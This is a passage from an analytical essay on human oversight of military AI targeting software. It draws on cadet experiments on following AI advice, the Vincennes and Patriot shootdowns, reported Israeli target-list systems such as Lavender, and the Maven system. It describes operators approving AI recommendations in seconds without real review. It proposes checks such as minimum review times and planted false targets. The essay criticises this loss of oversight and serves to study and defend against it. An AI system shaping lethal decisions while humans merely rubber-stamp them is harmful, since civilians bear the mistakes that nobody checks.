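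Soldiers may behave differently from the public. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They analysed the easier rounds, in which participants could compare the aircraft with a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, they estimated that a cadet had an 8.3 per cent chance of following it, compared with 18.2 per cent for a member of the public. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested.

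The cadets' training may well have helped, but the experiment cannot establish this, because the researchers surveyed the two groups three years apart and cadets differ from other students in more than their training. The experiment also tested only errors of commission, so it does not show whether cadets would notice an aircraft that the software had missed.

Both groups were recorded as rejecting correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but that figure is probably too high and so probably overstates algorithm aversion. The researchers counted advice as followed only when someone switched answers, so a cadet who was right from the start and stayed right may have been recorded as rejecting the advice. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice was due in four rounds out of nine, so about 524 rounds should have included it. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, close to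 that total, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer.

Holbrook's participants gave way much more often than the cadets, probably partly because they had less access to evidence. The cadets could check the picture against the guide, while people in the drone simulation had only a memory that they did not trust. The percentages are not directly comparable, however, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements.

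Most of these sessions were also short. An officer who has used the same system for months may have learned its weaknesses, or may have stopped looking for them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who worked with a robot or human adviser for three months, but the adviser gave advice on ethics, not on identifying targets.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

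People failed in opposite ways in two well-documented accidents. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later, the ship shot down the Airbus, killing all 290 people on board.

The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, examined the data the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded. The aircraft had been climbing steadily and answering with a transponder code of the kind airliners use. But one crew member reported a military code, probably because his equipment was still set to the area around the airport and had picked up another aircraft. Others told the captain that the airliner was descending towards the ship. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the aircraft. The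 inquiry concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led crew members to distort the data without realising it.

Aegis supplied the correct height and transponder code, but people had to work out from them what the aircraft was. They misread the data rather than overruling a recommendation, so the inquiry does not fully support Kahn and colleagues, who in the West Point paper treat this as a case of algorithm aversion and write that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner. The displays made the data easier to misread, because the large screens did not show the aircraft's height and operators had to follow it as a changing number on a small one. A Navy research programme later designed a prototype that presented such data as graphs and left as much of the decision as possible to the crew.

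The Patriot accidents of 2003 began with software errors. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both men on board. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The British board of inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad. The Tornado did not answer the battery's transponder challenge, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

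The crew also lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace. Another unit might have known that a friendly aircraft was returning along that path, but the crew had only the track that the software had misidentified and the absence of a transponder signal. Examining this evidence more carefully might not have helped.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American Hornet and killed its pilot after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found that operators had learned to trust the software.

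The board's figures also show that a generally reliable classifier can still produce a high proportion of false alarms. The board counted about 41,000 allied flights during the main phase of the war, but only nine ballistic missile attacks. If the software had recognised every missile and mistaken just one allied flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised nine correct alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. A crew trained mainly against simulated missiles would have had little reason to expect this.

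The *Vincennes* crew should have relied more on their display, but the Patriot crew should have doubted theirs, so an order to trust machines more might have prevented the first accident but would not have prevented the second. Both crews needed a quick way to test their belief that they were under attack. A clear graph of the aircraft's altitude might have been enough on the *Vincennes*, while the Patriot crew needed information from outside their system.

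### Target lists in Gaza

A Patriot crew sees one track at a time, but software that recommends targets can produce a long list. Such a system might score each person by comparing their phone records, movements and contacts with those of known fighters. Commanders decide how high a score must be for someone to count as a target and, as with any detection threshold, must trade missed targets against false alarms.

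Israel has reportedly used several of these systems in Gaza. Habsora, or "the Gospel", recommends targets from combined intelligence sources, and Lavender produces lists of suspected fighters. Blanchard and Bruun describe a third system, "Where's Daddy?", which reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a previously chosen person arrives at a particular place. Even if that person has been correctly identified, he may be at home with his family, so the alert settles only part of the decision to attack.

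The best-known account of Lavender comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers for *+972 Magazine* in 2024. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to Abraham, the army allowed officers to rely on the lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent correct. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, cites this reporting as a documented case of approval without real oversight, because officers neither examined nor understood how the system classified people.

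If the error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would have been wrongly marked, though the army did not attack everyone listed. Checking that a target is male would catch very few of these mistakes, because most of the people wrongly marked as fighters would be men, as would nearly all of those correctly marked. In the earlier formula, *a* and *b* would both be close to 100 per cent. Studying the same file for longer might not have helped much either, unless the file contained evidence that the software had not used.

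The Israeli military disputes this account. It denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently. Relying on a later Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect. They attribute Israel's use of Lavender to the confidence levels commanders accepted under its rules of engagement.

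Outsiders cannot easily resolve this conflict of evidence, because the officers were anonymous and the army controls the records. Both explanations could also be true, since commanders who accept a low level of confidence may see little need for a long review. Even if every analyst followed the rules carefully, whoever set the required score had already decided how many mistakes to tolerate, without knowing whom those mistakes would affect. That is a human decision, but it is as general as a decision to attack any frigate of a certain class.

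When target production speeds up, an army that wants more targets but does not add analysts will be strongly tempted to shorten each review. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while its new system produced 100 in a day. Reviewing 100 targets independently would take one person 50 hours at 30 minutes each, or about 33 minutes at 20 seconds each.

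### Maven and the war with Iran

The American Maven Smart System combines images and other data to help staff find targets and pass them to commanders. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that one officer estimated he could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which would cut his average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds.

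According to figures from the corps in the same Bloomberg report, its soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, or less than 30 per cent in snow. An officer's 45 seconds mattered because, at that time, a person who looked at the image could be expected to correct many of the software's mistakes. The later version that US forces used against Iran in 2026 may be much better.

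In the war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to give senior commanders, within minutes, information that had previously taken hours or days to reach them. Kahn and colleagues call such software a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period. An analyst who saves an hour collecting photographs can spend it studying them, so speed alone is not evidence of carelessness. But commanders can also use the hour to attack more targets, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that faster decisions allow more attacks before better information arrives. In Minab, a strike based on outdated intelligence hit a girls' school. Whether or not software proposed the target, someone needed time to notice that the intelligence was out of date.

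American rules for buying software may not catch this problem early. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) tested the Pentagon's pathway for acquiring software quickly against an imaginary programme for targeting AI. The programme's manager would be subject to the department's general policies on responsible AI. But the pathway has no fixed step for verifying, before the programme moves from planning to execution, that the design makes meaningful human oversight technically possible. A manager could therefore leave out the screen that shows an analyst the original image without failing any required check at that stage.

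### How close a list comes to an autonomous weapon

Blanchard and Bruun compare how mistakes by decision-support systems and autonomous weapons lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same error by a decision-support system causes harm only when a person accepts the output and acts on it. Making autonomous weapons safer therefore depends largely on limits set before launch and on ways to stop an attack, while making decision-support systems safer depends on whether users can question and correct their recommendations.

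This difference can shrink until it hardly matters. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias can lead a person to approve the software's recommendations passively, and that armed forces would then in effect be using the software as an autonomous weapon. They add that some experimental programmes connect decision-support software to fire control, so that it can cue a weapon automatically. If an operator had only ten seconds to cancel and no other evidence to consult, it would be rather misleading to call the system decision support.

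Software that recommends targets can influence more stages of an attack than an autonomous weapon, which selects targets only during a mission. The software can help draw up target lists weeks earlier and assess the damage afterwards. If the assessment uses the same stored target description, it could repeat the original mistake, and developers would learn as little from it as from a weapon's own log.

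Despite this wider influence, no international forum is dedicated to decision-support systems in targeting. States could add them to the talks on autonomous weapons, do nothing specific or create a separate process, which Blanchard and Bruun recommend they consider. New weapons must undergo a legal review, but it is less clear whether this software needs one. The Red Cross thinks it does if armed forces build it into a weapon or if it influences how they use one. That seems right, since a review of the missile alone would not cover the target list that determined where it was sent.

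### Time, evidence and the power to refuse

Hepworth and colleagues have a good reply to the claim that software which shapes a decision has already made part of it. They point out that the same could be said of any information a person assesses. A scout who reports three trucks and misses a fourth also shapes what the commander does. Few people would say the scout chose the target, because the commander can question the report, compare it with other information and decide against an attack.

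Some experimental evidence supports leaving weapon release to a person. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared full automation with an arrangement in which a computer found and identified the target but the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under the shared arrangement, which suggests that having something to decide kept them more alert. However, this does not show that they would have noticed a wrongly identified target.

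The reply works only if the person making the final decision can correct a mistake, which takes time. A few seconds may be enough for an incoming missile, but finding out whether a man belongs to an armed group can take days, however good the software is. An army could set a minimum review time for each type of target and stop adding names to its target list when its analysts fall behind.

The person also needs independent evidence. A second analyst who reads the same file with the same label adds little, as the Patriot crew's position suggests. A recent photograph, a call to another unit or a source the software has not used would add much more. Analysts could also record their own judgement of an image before seeing the label, as participants did in the aircraft experiments. Holbrook's results suggest that this would not be enough on its own, because people who had already answered still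 changed their answers to match a robot's random ones.

Finally, the person needs the *power to refuse*, in practice as well as on paper. Refusals leave a record that commanders can examine. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, the chance that 50 in a row are all right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, so an analyst who approves 50 in a row has almost certainly let a mistake through. Commanders could estimate *b* directly by adding known false targets to the list and removing them before anyone acts, much as airport security services insert images of weapons among the scans of real luggage. The test would be of little use, though, in a headquarters where analysts have to explain every refusal to a superior but never an approval.
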